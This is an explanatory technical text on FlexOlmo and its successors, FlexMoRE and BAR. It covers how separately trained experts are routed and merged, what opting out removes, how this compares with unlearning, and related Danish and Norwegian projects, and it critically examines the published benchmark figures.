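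### Routing one token

Suppose a merged model has three experts (public, hospital and news), uses two per token, and is processing the word "discharge" in a question about a patient. In one layer, the experts' router rows give raw scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9. The two private experts each have a bias of −0.2, a value made up for this example.

| Expert | Raw score | Bias | Final score | Softmax over all three | Softmax over the chosen two |
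|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Hospital | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| News | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.22 | – |

The hospital and public experts have the highest final scores, so the router chooses them. If it rescales their weights to add up to one, the layer's output is

y = 0.52·M₁(x) + 0.48·M₀(x)

where M₁ is the hospital's expert. Without the bias the router would have chosen the same two, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. An equal bias on both private experts can never change which of them ranks higher. When the model is in use, it only shifts the balance between the private experts and the public one, and any help in telling the hospital from the publisher has to come from its effect on training.

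The released software skips the rescaling. OLMo-core applies the softmax to all the scores and by default leaves the chosen experts' weights unchanged, and vLLM is set up the same way. The output would then be 0.41·M₁(x) + 0.37·M₀(x). The two weights keep the same proportions but add up to 0.78 instead of 1, because the news expert's weight is dropped. An expert that the router doesn't choose can therefore still affect the output. If the publisher withdrew, the two remaining weights for this token would rise to 0.52 and 0.48.

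The model makes this choice again in each layer, with different rows and a different x. A question of ten tokens involves 320 choices, and the hospital's expert may be chosen in some layers and not others, even for the same token.

### Tuning the router on public look-alikes

The merged model is ready to use at this point, but its private rows have still never competed with each other. Joint training would fix that, if the owners could pool their text. Shi and colleagues offer an optional substitute that uses only public documents:

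1. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones. The team used a model of 22 million weights and 250,000 documents from each side.
2. The owner runs the classifier over public documents and picks those that look most like its own. This proxy set is far smaller than one per cent of the owner's data.
3. Whoever holds the merged model trains all the router rows, now including the public one, on a mixture of the proxy sets and general public text. The experts do not change. The team used 5 billion tokens in total.

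The hospital's proxy set might contain case reports and pages from medical textbooks, and the publisher's might contain blog posts about current events. With both sets, the router's rows can learn by direct comparison which expert should handle which text.

This works better when the public text contains documents that closely resemble the private ones. The classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate on every domain, so few public documents can have been mistaken for private ones. That was probably a minor problem for the news set, which the team had separated from the same web crawl as the public text. But real patient notes are rare on the open web, and a hospital's closest matches might be medical articles, which are written quite differently.

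It is also unclear how much the merged model needs router tuning. In the four-expert test, tuning raised the average score only from 46.7 to 47.8, but the published figures for the downloadable seven-expert model conflict. Ai2's model card, *Flex-public-7B-1T*, gives an average of 39.3 without tuning and 52.0 with it, while Shi and colleagues list 52.0 and 52.2 in a copy of the project's code repository. The public model alone scores 42.4, so if the model card is right, the merged model without tuning is worse than the public model it started from.

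### What leaves the owner's premises

For the hospital, the exchange at each stage is as follows:

- **Setting up:** nothing leaves. The hospital downloads the public model and the embedder.
- **Starting the router rows:** nothing leaves. The 1,000 sample documents and their embeddings stay in the hospital.
- **Training:** nothing leaves, and the hospital does not have to contact anyone.
- **Merging:** the hospital hands over its trained expert, with 4.3 billion weights, and its 32 router rows, with 131,072 numbers. At two bytes per number, this is a file of about 8.7 gigabytes. If the scheme uses a bias when the model runs, the hospital sends that too.
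- **Tuning the router, if the owners agree to it:** the hospital hands over its selection of public documents. The classifier that made the selection can stay where it is.

The hospital sends no private documents, but they shaped everything on this list. The expert is the main concern, since an extraction test by Shi and colleagues recovered a small share of one expert's training documents. The router rows reveal much less, though they began as an average of the hospital's records and probably still indicate the records' subjects. The selection of public documents is easier to overlook because each document is harmless, but a proxy set full of pages about one rare disease would suggest that the hospital treats many patients with it.

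### FlexMix, a simulation of private data

Shi and colleagues assembled a corpus called FlexMix, with a public part and seven closed sets that simulate private data. One team held all seven sets and acted as each owner in turn, and no hospital or publisher took part in the experiments. The public part has 2.37 trillion tokens of web text, and the public model was trained on one trillion of them.

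| Closed set | Tokens (billions) | Where it came from | Passes in 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 201.9 | Web pages picked out by a classifier | 0.2 |
| News | 158.0 | Web pages picked out by a classifier | 0.3 |
| Educational text | 102.2 | Digitised PDFs | 0.5 |
| Code | 83.0 | Public code repositories | 0.6 |
| Academic | 58.6 | Open-access papers | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 20.3 | Web pages and problem sets | 2.5 |
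| Reddit | 9.9 | Posts and comments, rewritten | 5.1 |

The team chose datasets that had always been closed, had once been public but were now restricted (such as Reddit posts), or covered subjects with little good public text. The final version of the paper describes the sets as "either real or simulated". The educational expert was not released, which suggests that at least one set came with real restrictions. Most of the others consist of material that anyone could once download.

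The test is easier than a real case in some respects. Even the smallest set has almost 10 billion tokens. Many data owners would have far less, so they would need to repeat their text more often or stop training sooner. The team designed the sets not to overlap with the public text, but they relied on a classifier to separate out news and creative writing, and any news article it missed stayed in the public text.

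The Reddit set is the least like an owner's raw data. The team took a dump of posts from March 2023, paired each post with its top comment, and filtered out deleted, adult and automated content. It searched the remaining posts using queries adapted from the test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and kept 151 forums that came up often. The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite the posts as academic questions and answers in formats modelled on MMLU. In a trial with another model, training on the rewritten text gave an MMLU score of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the filtered posts.

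The team also used MMLU as one of its benchmarks for FlexOlmo, so the Reddit expert had an advantage there that ordinary forum posts would not have given it. The rewriting would also be awkward for a real data owner such as a hospital, which would be sending its records to an outside company before training began unless it ran the rewriting model on its own machines.

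## FlexOlmo: benchmark results and what opting out removes

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo in two main experiments. In the smaller one, they combined the public model with experts for mathematics, educational text and code, and compared the result with other merging methods on 24 benchmark tasks. Every method started from the same public model.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
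| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with joint training on public text only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| Weighted average of the models' weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Pooled training, equal compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
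| Pooled training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The average gives equal weight to eight groups of tasks, so two mathematics tests count for as much as nine multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense. FlexOlmo's average is 10.9 points higher than the public model's. The public model could hardly do mathematics or write code, and those two groups account for about two thirds of the gain.

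Mathematics also explains most of FlexOlmo's lead over Branch-Train-Merge, the best of the earlier methods. Without mathematics, the lead shrinks from 4.4 points to about 0.9, and Branch-Train-Merge is ahead on code. Branch-Train-Merge's low mathematics score is odd, since its mathematics expert scored 50.4 alone. Shi and colleagues set each expert's weight from the test question, whereas the original formula updates the weights as the text grows. A school arithmetic problem is mostly ordinary English, which several experts predict well, so the mathematics expert probably had too little influence on the answer. FlexOlmo's router, by contrast, chooses experts again for every token in every layer.

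Comparing FlexOlmo with models trained on pooled data shows how much the data restrictions lower its scores. Shi and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on the public and closed text together, which real owners would not allow. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, this model got through only half the data and scored 1.5 points lower than FlexOlmo. With twice the compute, it used all the data and scored 3.7 points higher. Shi and colleagues call FlexOlmo slightly worse in this comparison, but the gap is nearly as large as FlexOlmo's lead over Branch-Train-Merge. FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the improvement that pooling brought over the public model, and it fell furthest behind on code.

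Shi and colleagues say that repeating the training runs would have cost too much. The tests also add some noise, because this experiment used only 100 questions per subtask. When the larger experiment tested the same experts with 1,000 questions per subtask, the mathematics expert's score on its own subject rose from 50.4 to 53.1, but averages over all eight groups changed by less than half a point. A lead of four points is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of questions, though a second training run might give a different result.

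### Eight datasets

The larger experiment adds experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit, and covers 31 tasks.

| Task group | Public model | Matching expert alone | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
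| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Average of all groups | 42.4 | – | 47.6 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo matches or surpasses the specialised experts on news and scientific literature, but it scores about four or five points below the mathematics, code and poetry experts on their own subjects. Shi and colleagues' claim that it matches or surpasses the experts on their own subjects is therefore only partly true. An owner who only wants help with its own subject might do better not to share its expert.

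However, the experts do poorly at everything else. The news expert scored 46.5 on general multiple-choice questions, compared with 68.7 for the public model it started from. FlexOlmo scored 70.8 on those questions, higher than the public model or any of the experts. This is the best evidence that owners gain from joining, although FlexOlmo beat the public model by only two points.

Adding four owners improved FlexOlmo on news, poetry and scientific papers but made little difference elsewhere, including on the subjects already covered. On the eight groups of tasks that both experiments share, it averaged 47.8 with four experts and 47.4 with eight. Even the Reddit posts that the team had rewritten in the style of MMLU had little visible effect on that benchmark, where the score rose from 59.9 to 60.4 after the four experts were added. This experiment included no pooled model, so it is unknown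 whether the gap to pooled training widens as more owners join.

### The 41 per cent figure

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 41 per cent over the public model, but the published averages show smaller improvements of 30 per cent (from 36.9 to 47.8) and 24 per cent (from 42.4 to 52.4). The abstract also reports a gain of 10.1 per cent over earlier merging methods, which does match the ratio of the averages in both experiments.

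Other ways of averaging do not produce 41 per cent either. In the larger experiment, averaging the percentage gains of the groups gives about 190 per cent, because the code score rose from 1.1 to 17.2. Counting each of the 31 tasks equally gives about 17 per cent. Shi and colleagues show no calculation, so the origin of the figure is unclear. The published scores support a gain of 24 per cent for the full model.

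### What each part of the method contributes

Coordinated training, in which each owner trains beside the frozen public expert, matters most. Removing it lowered the average score to 38.8, and about half of that drop came from mathematics, where the score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. A full copy of the public model trained on the same mathematics data scored 50.4 on its own, so experts trained without coordination can learn the subject but lose most of that skill in the merge.

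The router's design matters less. Without the negative bias and the document embeddings, the average was still 44.4, slightly higher than the 43.5 from initializing the router's rows with the public model's internal values, so a poorly chosen initialization may be worse than none.

Shi and colleagues also varied how many experts process each token. MMLU scores rose until four were active and then levelled off, so the full model uses four of its eight experts. The router tends to pick the expert that matches the text, but it often picks the public expert too. Because half the experts process each token, a record of which ones were active would list several owners for almost any sentence. FlexOlmo therefore does little for attribution, the third question that owners need answered.

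### A stronger public model

The public model was so weak in mathematics and code that the experts had a lot of room to improve it. To test whether the method also helps a stronger model, Shi and colleagues started from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, taken after 4 trillion tokens of training. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens to make the public expert, then trained a mathematics expert and a code expert on 50 billion tokens each.

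The resulting model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for the released OLMo 2, which received the same amount of further training from the same checkpoint. Most of the difference again came from mathematics (51.0 against 42.6) and code (18.9 against 13.3), while general multiple-choice scores were identical.

FlexOlmo needs 2.5 times as much compute to run in this comparison, because all three experts process every token. A single larger model that used the same compute to run might have performed as well, but the team did not test one. Both models also drew on the same datasets, so the comparison tests FlexOlmo's training method and does not measure what private data would add.

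### What deleting an expert deletes

Shi and colleagues required the design to remove an owner's data completely when that owner's module is taken out. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, says in Ai2's newsletter that an owner "could just opt out of the system without any major damage".

The paper states this guarantee without a proof, but the argument is short and follows from the training steps. Let P be the public model, D₁ to Dₙ the owners' datasets, and T the procedure that turns the public model and one dataset into an expert with its router rows. Before any router tuning, the merged model consists of

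P, T(P, D₁), T(P, D₂), …, T(P, Dₙ)

If the hospital's dataset is D₁, its records affect only T(P, D₁). Deleting that expert and its rows removes every weight that training on the records changed. The remaining weights are exactly those the other owners would have produced if the hospital had never taken part. This meets the strict standard for removal without any retraining.

Whoever runs the model can also switch an expert off for some users and leave it on for others, as the code host needs. But this only controls access, and the expert's weights stay on the server.

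### The news-removal test

To measure how opting out affects performance, Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the eight-expert model. The score for news writing fell. According to The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*, scores for the three other groups on the results chart (general multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics) stayed nearly the same. The paper gives no exact figures.

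This is reassuring for the owners who stay, but it does not show that the news articles are gone. In the news task, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model rates the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model scored 76.0 even though the team had tried to filter news out of its training text, and the full model scored only 80.7. The rating measures how well a model writes news, which is weak evidence of whether it learned from a particular article. Trying to extract specific articles before and after the removal would be a more direct check.

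### Where the guarantee stops

Shi and colleagues did not test whether the guarantee holds in less tidy conditions, so the following limits are inferences from the design.

Opting out does not remove copies of an owner's data that are in the public text or in another owner's dataset. An owner has to check the public text for copies before joining, as with the seed corpus in Branch-Train-Merge, and can do so only if the developer publishes that text. Copies in another owner's closed dataset are harder to find, because only that owner can search it. For example, two newspapers may print the same agency report, and a patient who changes hospitals leaves records at both.

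Router tuning also weakens the guarantee. The hospital's expert is part of the model during tuning, so the other experts' router rows change in response to it. The hospital also helped choose the public documents used for tuning. After the hospital leaves, the other rows still carry some trace of its participation. The trace is probably faint, because the tuning text is public and the rows of all eight experts contain about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters.

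The owners can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of every row from before the tuning. When one of them leaves, the others can tune those rows again without that owner, which takes 5 billion tokens, a tenth of the text that one expert trains on. They could also go back to the untuned rows permanently. The strict guarantee applies to the untuned model, but the paper's best scores come from the tuned one. In the eight-set experiment, the untuned model averaged 51.3, compared with 52.4 for the tuned model, and it scored 53.2 on reading comprehension and trivia, below the public model's 58.8.

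Deleting an expert does not affect text the model has already produced. If a developer has trained another model on the merged model's answers, a technique called distillation, the second model has learned indirectly from the hospital's records and has no separate part to delete. If a developer trains the whole merged model further, for example to follow instructions, the shared weights adapt while the hospital's expert is present and keep those changes after the expert is deleted. The architecture cannot prevent either practice, though a contract can forbid both.

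An owner also cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Ai2 offers the news, code, creative writing, academic and Reddit experts as separate models on a public website. It could take one down, but existing copies would still work. For a dependable opt-out, the merged model must stay on servers run by a party that is bound to delete the expert on request. The owner would also need to inspect the files afterwards or trust that the party had deleted the expert.

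### When one patient withdraws

An opt-out removes a whole expert, so it suits a hospital that leaves the project but not a single patient who objects. To remove one patient's records, the hospital would have to retrain its expert from the public model without them. Repeating the full 50 billion tokens of training would take at least 1,800 GPU-hours. The hospital would also have to recalculate the starting point of its router rows, because the sample of documents used to calculate it might include one of the patient's. The other owners would only need to swap the old expert for the new one and repeat any router tuning.

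Researchers worked on this problem before FlexOlmo. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, summarises SISA, a method from 2021 whose name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, in isolation from the others.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
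4. Combine the models' predictions when someone uses the system.

To delete a record in SISA, the developer goes back to the copy of the model saved just before training on the slice that contains the record, and retrains only that shard's model from there. FlexOlmo resembles SISA with one shard per owner. Removing an owner's whole shard requires no retraining, and removing one record requires retraining only that owner's expert.

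The hospital could apply the same idea to its own data. If it trained five experts on 10 billion tokens each, removing a patient's data would require retraining only one expert, a fifth of the total training, as long as all of that patient's records were in one shard. But the hospital would have to store five times as many weights, and each expert would learn from less text. Shards based on hospital departments would probably work better than random ones, since Branch-Train-Merge worked with distinct domains but not with random slices. However, a patient treated in three departments would then have records in three shards.

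Abdullah X instead replays the training. The developer logs the document order, random seeds and learning rate at every step, and saves checkpoints. To delete a record, the system returns to the last checkpoint before the record was first used and repeats the rest of the training with the record's contribution set to zero. In tests with a model of 2.8 billion weights and a random 5 per cent of the examples removed, every number in the result matched a separate run that had left those examples out.

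How much training the system must repeat depends on how early the first deleted record appears. If a patient's k documents are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. The system must then replay an average of k/(k + 1) of the training, which is half for one document, 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. Abdullah X likewise concludes that large, scattered deletion requests force an almost complete replay. The exact match also depends on fixed software and a single graphics processor, on which 1,800 GPU-hours would take 75 days. The log may keep the identifiers of deleted records to mark their places, which is a further drawback for a hospital.

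The idea of a model that was never trained on certain data is ambiguous. Removing a document can change how the remaining ones are grouped into batches, and different batches produce slightly different weights. Abdullah X specifies one version by leaving an empty slot where each deleted document was. This ambiguity does not arise when an owner withdraws its whole expert from an untuned FlexOlmo model, because the other owners' training never depended on that expert.

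### Compared with unlearning after the fact

Most developers have a model they trained in the ordinary way and want to make it forget something. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that "unlearning" covers two different aims. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training, direct edits to the weights or a filter on what users see.

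Bogen and colleagues use the term "structural removal" for methods like SISA, which offer the same guarantee as training from scratch without the data but need less retraining. They note that these methods usually require a special training process from the start, so a developer cannot apply them to a finished model like Llama 3. FlexOlmo appeared after the first version of their paper, but its opt-out fits their description of structural removal. By contrast, most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress outputs, and the information may remain in the weights.

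Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, applied standard unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts models, with 14.3 and 30 billion weights, whose experts had been trained jointly. The methods often changed the router so that it avoided the experts holding the unwanted knowledge, but left much of that knowledge in place. On text that the models were supposed to retain, the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning fell as low as 0.21, where 1 means no change. An attacker with access to the weights could recover the supposedly forgotten knowledge in 11 per cent of cases by forcing the original experts back into use. The GRIP method, which limits how far the router can change, reduced this to 3 per cent.

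A FlexOlmo expert that was switched off but not deleted would have the same weakness, because anyone with the full set of weights could restore its router rows. A hospital that withdraws permanently should therefore insist on deletion. Switching off is better suited to controlling who can use an expert.

Even removing data completely does not control what a model can produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained none of the copyrighted images and showed him only in personal photographs. They also describe a model trained on the records of people similar to a certain person, but not on that person's own records. If a user supplies that person's address and other details, the model may correctly infer something about their health.

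A model could therefore still guess a patient's illness accurately after the hospital has deleted its expert. If the patient objected to the use of their records, the deletion resolves that objection. Preventing the model from discussing the patient at all would require an output filter, which would need enough information about the patient to recognise them.

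## FlexMoRE and BAR: smaller experts and separate post-training

A FlexOlmo model grows with every owner who joins. The full version has 37 billion weights with eight experts, and it uses about 20 billion of them for each token when four experts are active. The other 17 billion belong to the four idle experts, so each expert adds about 4.25 billion weights, and the shared parts account for about 3 billion. Pirchert and colleagues give a more exact figure of 4.33 billion per expert. A model with fifty owners would have about 224 billion weights and need almost 450 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Leaving experts idle saves computation but not memory, because the router may choose any of them for the next token.

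Two systems from 2026 build on FlexOlmo. In February, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the Danish dictionary company Ordbogen published FlexMoRE, which makes the experts smaller. In April, researchers at Ai2 and two American universities published BAR, which extends separate training to post-training.

### Replacing an expert with an adapter

An owner's expert starts as a copy of the public expert, so the changes that training made are enough to describe it. If W₀ is a table of weights in the public expert and W₁ is the same table in the hospital's expert, the change is W₁ − W₀. This table of changes is as large as the original, but a low-rank adapter approximates it with the product of two much thinner tables:

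W₁ ≈ W₀ + B·A

For a table of 4,096 by 11,008 weights, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 11,008 columns, where r is the rank. A rank-1 adapter can detect one pattern in its input and shift the output in one direction in response. A rank-64 adapter can do this for 64 patterns, each with its own direction. At rank 64, A and B together hold 64 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 966,656 weights, about 2 per cent of the 45 million in the full table. An expert has 96 of these tables, so its adapter needs about 1.45 million weights per unit of rank. Above a rank of about 3,000, the adapter would be larger than the expert it replaces.

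Pirchert and colleagues calculated B and A using singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table into rank-1 pieces and orders them by size. They kept only the r largest pieces. This method needs just the finished weights, so they made adapters from the six experts Ai2 had published without any training or original text. The router still has one row per expert, and when it picks an adapter, the model runs the public expert with the adapter's changes added.

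The method reduces the memory needed to run the merged model, but an owner still has to train a full-size expert before compressing it. The hospital could instead train an adapter directly beside the frozen public expert, which would involve far fewer weights. The design allows this, but Pirchert and colleagues did not test it.

An owner can opt out by withdrawing its adapter, just as with a full FlexOlmo expert, as long as the adapter modifies the public expert. But FlexMoRE also allows adapters that modify another owner's expert. If the publisher built its adapter on the hospital's expert, the hospital could not leave without breaking the publisher's part of the model. The experiments used only the public expert as a base, and a scheme for data owners would be wise to do the same.

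### What the smaller model keeps

Pirchert and colleagues tested each adapter beside the public expert and picked the rank that scored best on nine general multiple-choice tests.

| Expert | Chosen rank | Weights in the adapter | Saving against a full expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,048 | 2.97 billion | 31% |
| Creative writing | 128 | 186 million | 96% |
| Reddit | 128 | 186 million | 96% |
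| Code | 64 | 93 million | 98% |
| Academic | 8 | 12 million | 99.7% |
| News | 1 | 1.6 million | 99.96% |

The merged model has 10.75 billion weights, compared with 33.27 billion for FlexOlmo with the same experts at full size, a reduction the paper gives as 67 per cent. At two bytes per weight, the merged model needs about 22 gigabytes of memory instead of 67, so it can fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. The mathematics adapter accounts for 86 per cent of the weights that the six adapters add.

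With four experts active, FlexMoRE averaged 47.2 on six groups of tests and full-size FlexOlmo averaged 45.5. One of those groups, the multiple-choice tests, was also used to pick the ranks, which could have inflated FlexMoRE's average. But FlexMoRE leads by 1.6 points on the other five groups, so the way the ranks were chosen explains little of the difference.

The paper's largest reported gain, 14 per cent with all seven experts active, is less reliable. Five of the six FlexMoRE scores it is based on match the scores with four active experts to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

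More seriously, the six groups leave out FlexOlmo's tests of mathematics, code, news writing, poetry and scientific literature. Mathematics and code accounted for about two thirds of FlexOlmo's gain in its smaller experiment. A rank-1 news adapter is almost the same as the public expert, yet it had the best multiple-choice score of all the adapters (69.1, against 66.0 for the full-size news expert). The small adapters probably do well on general tests because they change the public model less. The scores don't show whether the news adapter still helps with news, and the comparison doesn't include the public model alone. A publisher would need to test several ranks on its own kind of text before discarding the full expert.

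Pirchert and colleagues also measured how scores changed with rank. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, each doubling of the rank raised the merged model's score by about one point when two experts were active. On reading comprehension and trivia, each doubling lowered it by about 0.4 points. For single adapters, the median best rank was 4 on the MMLU exam and almost 2,900 on BIG-Bench Hard. The paper concludes that reasoning tasks need higher ranks than knowledge tasks.

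The evidence for the reasoning half of this conclusion is fairly good, though much of it comes from the mathematics expert, the only one whose average score rose clearly with rank. Even at rank 2,048, that expert scored 42.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 45.9 at full size. The knowledge half is harder to apply to private data. MMLU and trivia questions test general facts, many of which the public model had already learned, so a low best rank may only mean that larger adapters interfere with that knowledge. The results don't show that a rank-4 adapter could store the information in a hospital's records.

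### Danish Foundation Models and the search for real closed data

FlexMoRE came out of Danish Foundation Models, a national project to build open language models for Danish. Lundgreen (2026), in *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*, lists its main partners as three universities (Aarhus, Copenhagen and Southern Denmark) and the Alexandra Institute, with Ordbogen also playing a key role. The Danish government funds the project with a grant of 30.7 million kroner, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*.

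Separate training suits the project because, as Ai2 explains, the hospitals, public bodies and smaller companies that would gain most from a good Danish model often hold text they cannot share. The project's long-term aim is to let users download only the experts they need, such as those for two languages and a few subjects, and run them on their own machines. But full-size FlexOlmo experts were too large for many partners' computers. Ai2 took no part in the FlexMoRE research, so FlexMoRE is an independent test of whether others can build on FlexOlmo's design.

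There is no public evidence that any institution has trained a FlexOlmo-style expert on its own closed data. In its August 2025 newsletter, Ai2 invited organisations with sensitive data to become the first partners, but it has not announced an expert trained by one of them. Its July 2026 article on the Danish project describes FlexMoRE's architecture and the project's plans, and the experts in FlexMoRE are Ai2's own. The hospital study by Burkhart and colleagues used real patient records, but it tested federated learning and did not build a merged model from separate experts.

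When the Danish project has used closed data, it has trained centrally. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's strongest model so far, a single network of 1.78 billion weights trained on 161 datasets, all but two of them public. The library company DBC and the encyclopedia Lex.dk supplied the other two on the condition that the project would not publish their text. The team turned the documents into exercises, such as summarising a book review or answering a question about an encyclopedia article, instead of training on them directly. This gives the model less chance to memorise the originals, but DBC and Lex.dk still had to hand over their text, and the model has no expert that either could withdraw.

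The project also relies on central storage. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase* (2026), researchers can store and work on datasets from libraries and media organisations on UCloud, a national research computing platform. SDU eScience, the centre that runs UCloud, says the platform will support work with sensitive data, with patient confidentiality in mind. This arrangement is closer to the secure environments of the European health data law than to training on the data owner's premises.

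Norway has also chosen agreements over separate training. The country pays for copyrighted newspaper text, and its National Library used that text in both the basic training and the fine-tuning of new Norwegian models, as Urke reported in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* (2026). NbAiLab, the library's AI laboratory, releases two versions. The full models include the newspaper material and have a licence that restricts attempts to recreate it, while the open models leave it out. The fine-tuning data for the two differ by only 10,000 tasks derived from newspapers. Users can choose a model with or without the newspapers, but the full models have no separate part for each newspaper that could be removed if that newspaper wanted to leave.

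In both countries, publishers are willing to provide text if they find the terms acceptable, so separate training is less urgent for them than for hospitals. The Danish team kept hospital records out of Mimir by excluding personal information.

### Training experts after pretraining

FlexOlmo's owners train on raw text, which gives them a model that continues documents. Turning it into a useful assistant takes post-training, and the shared weights would normally change during that stage. BAR, short for Branch-Adapt-Route, gives each skill its own post-training instead. *Train Separately, Merge Together* describes experts for mathematics, code, tool use (calling outside programs) and safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones). The starting point is a 7-billion-weight chat model based on OLMo 2, and the process is as follows:

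1. Pair a frozen copy of the chat model's feedforward parts, called the anchor, with a new expert that starts from the same model before its post-training.
2. For mathematics and code, train the new expert on 50 billion tokens of raw text from its domain. The shared parts stay frozen, as in FlexOlmo.
3. Fine-tune each expert on example questions and answers, and unfreeze the model's input and output tables, which convert tokens to numbers and back.
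4. For mathematics and code, apply reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. All the shared parts can now change.
5. Put the four experts beside the anchor, and average the shared parts that have become different.
6. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples from every domain.

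In step 3, the team mixed each domain's examples with general conversations. The mathematics expert scored 40.9 on chat with this mixture and 15.7 without the general conversations. A data owner could easily do the same, because the general conversations can be public.

The team tested the merged model on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the seven category scores. The knowledge and reasoning scores changed little.

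| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of separately trained models' weights | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Continued post-training of one model | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining on all domains, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
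| **BAR** | **49.1** | **38.7** | **56.2** | **49.9** | **45.6** | **94.0** |
| Full retraining, including raw text | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

Full retraining is the fairest comparison because it also includes the additional raw text. BAR scores 1.4 points lower, mostly because it is weaker on code and chat, but it does better on safety. According to the paper, this is because ordinary post-training ends with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which makes a model lose some of its earlier safety training. BAR trains its experts separately, so training one skill cannot overwrite another. BAR's lead over Branch-Train-MiX comes entirely from code, and the two are level on average across the other six categories.

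BAR was also meant to preserve the starting model's general abilities, but it only partly succeeded. The chat score fell by ten points, about twice as much as with either kind of retraining. The merged model also takes a lot of compute to run, because its best result requires all five experts for every token. It scores 48.2 with four experts but only 36.8 with three. When every expert processes every token, a list of the active experts can't show which owner's data an answer came from.

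Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the merged model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. A data owner could likewise improve its own expert without asking the other owners to retrain theirs.

### Why the shared parts could not stay frozen

In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains only their own expert and router row, and BAR first tried the same approach. It failed for tool use because the training data contains new tokens, such as markers that open a call to an outside program. Each token has a row in the model's input table, and a new token's row has no learned meaning at first. Freezing the input table keeps it that way, and freezing the output table prevents the model from learning when to produce the token. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with both tables frozen, barely above the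 19.6 of a model with no tool training, and 46.4 with both unfrozen.

The model made no progress in reinforcement learning for mathematics while the shared parts were frozen. The paper suggests that training on raw text mainly adds knowledge, which the feedforward parts can store, whereas reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves, including which earlier tokens it attends to while solving a problem. The experiments show that unfreezing the shared parts helps, but they do not test this explanation directly.

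Averaging the shared parts afterwards did little damage to performance. The mathematics expert scored 55.8 on mathematics before the merge, and the merged model scored 56.2. Averaging complete models failed badly, with an overall score of 6.5. In BAR, the anchor and the freezing during the raw-text stage probably kept the shared parts similar enough to be averaged.

### What this does to opting out

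BAR's developers wanted to make models cheaper to extend, and they did not design it for private data. If data owners adopted the method, however, deleting an expert would no longer delete all traces of its data. Suppose that four owners each train an expert with reinforcement learning. If s₀ is a shared weight before training and d₁ to d₄ are the changes that the owners' training made to it, the merged model contains

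s = s₀ + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)/4

If the hospital is the first owner, deleting its expert and router row leaves d₁/4 in this weight and similar remnants in all the other shared weights. The hospital's examples have also affected the other experts' router rows.

The remaining owners could still remove the data completely by rebuilding the model. Each trained without the hospital's records, so their versions of the shared parts contain nothing from them. Whoever assembles the model would average those three versions and train a new router without the hospital's examples. This takes much less computing than retraining the experts, but it works only if someone kept every owner's version from before the averaging.

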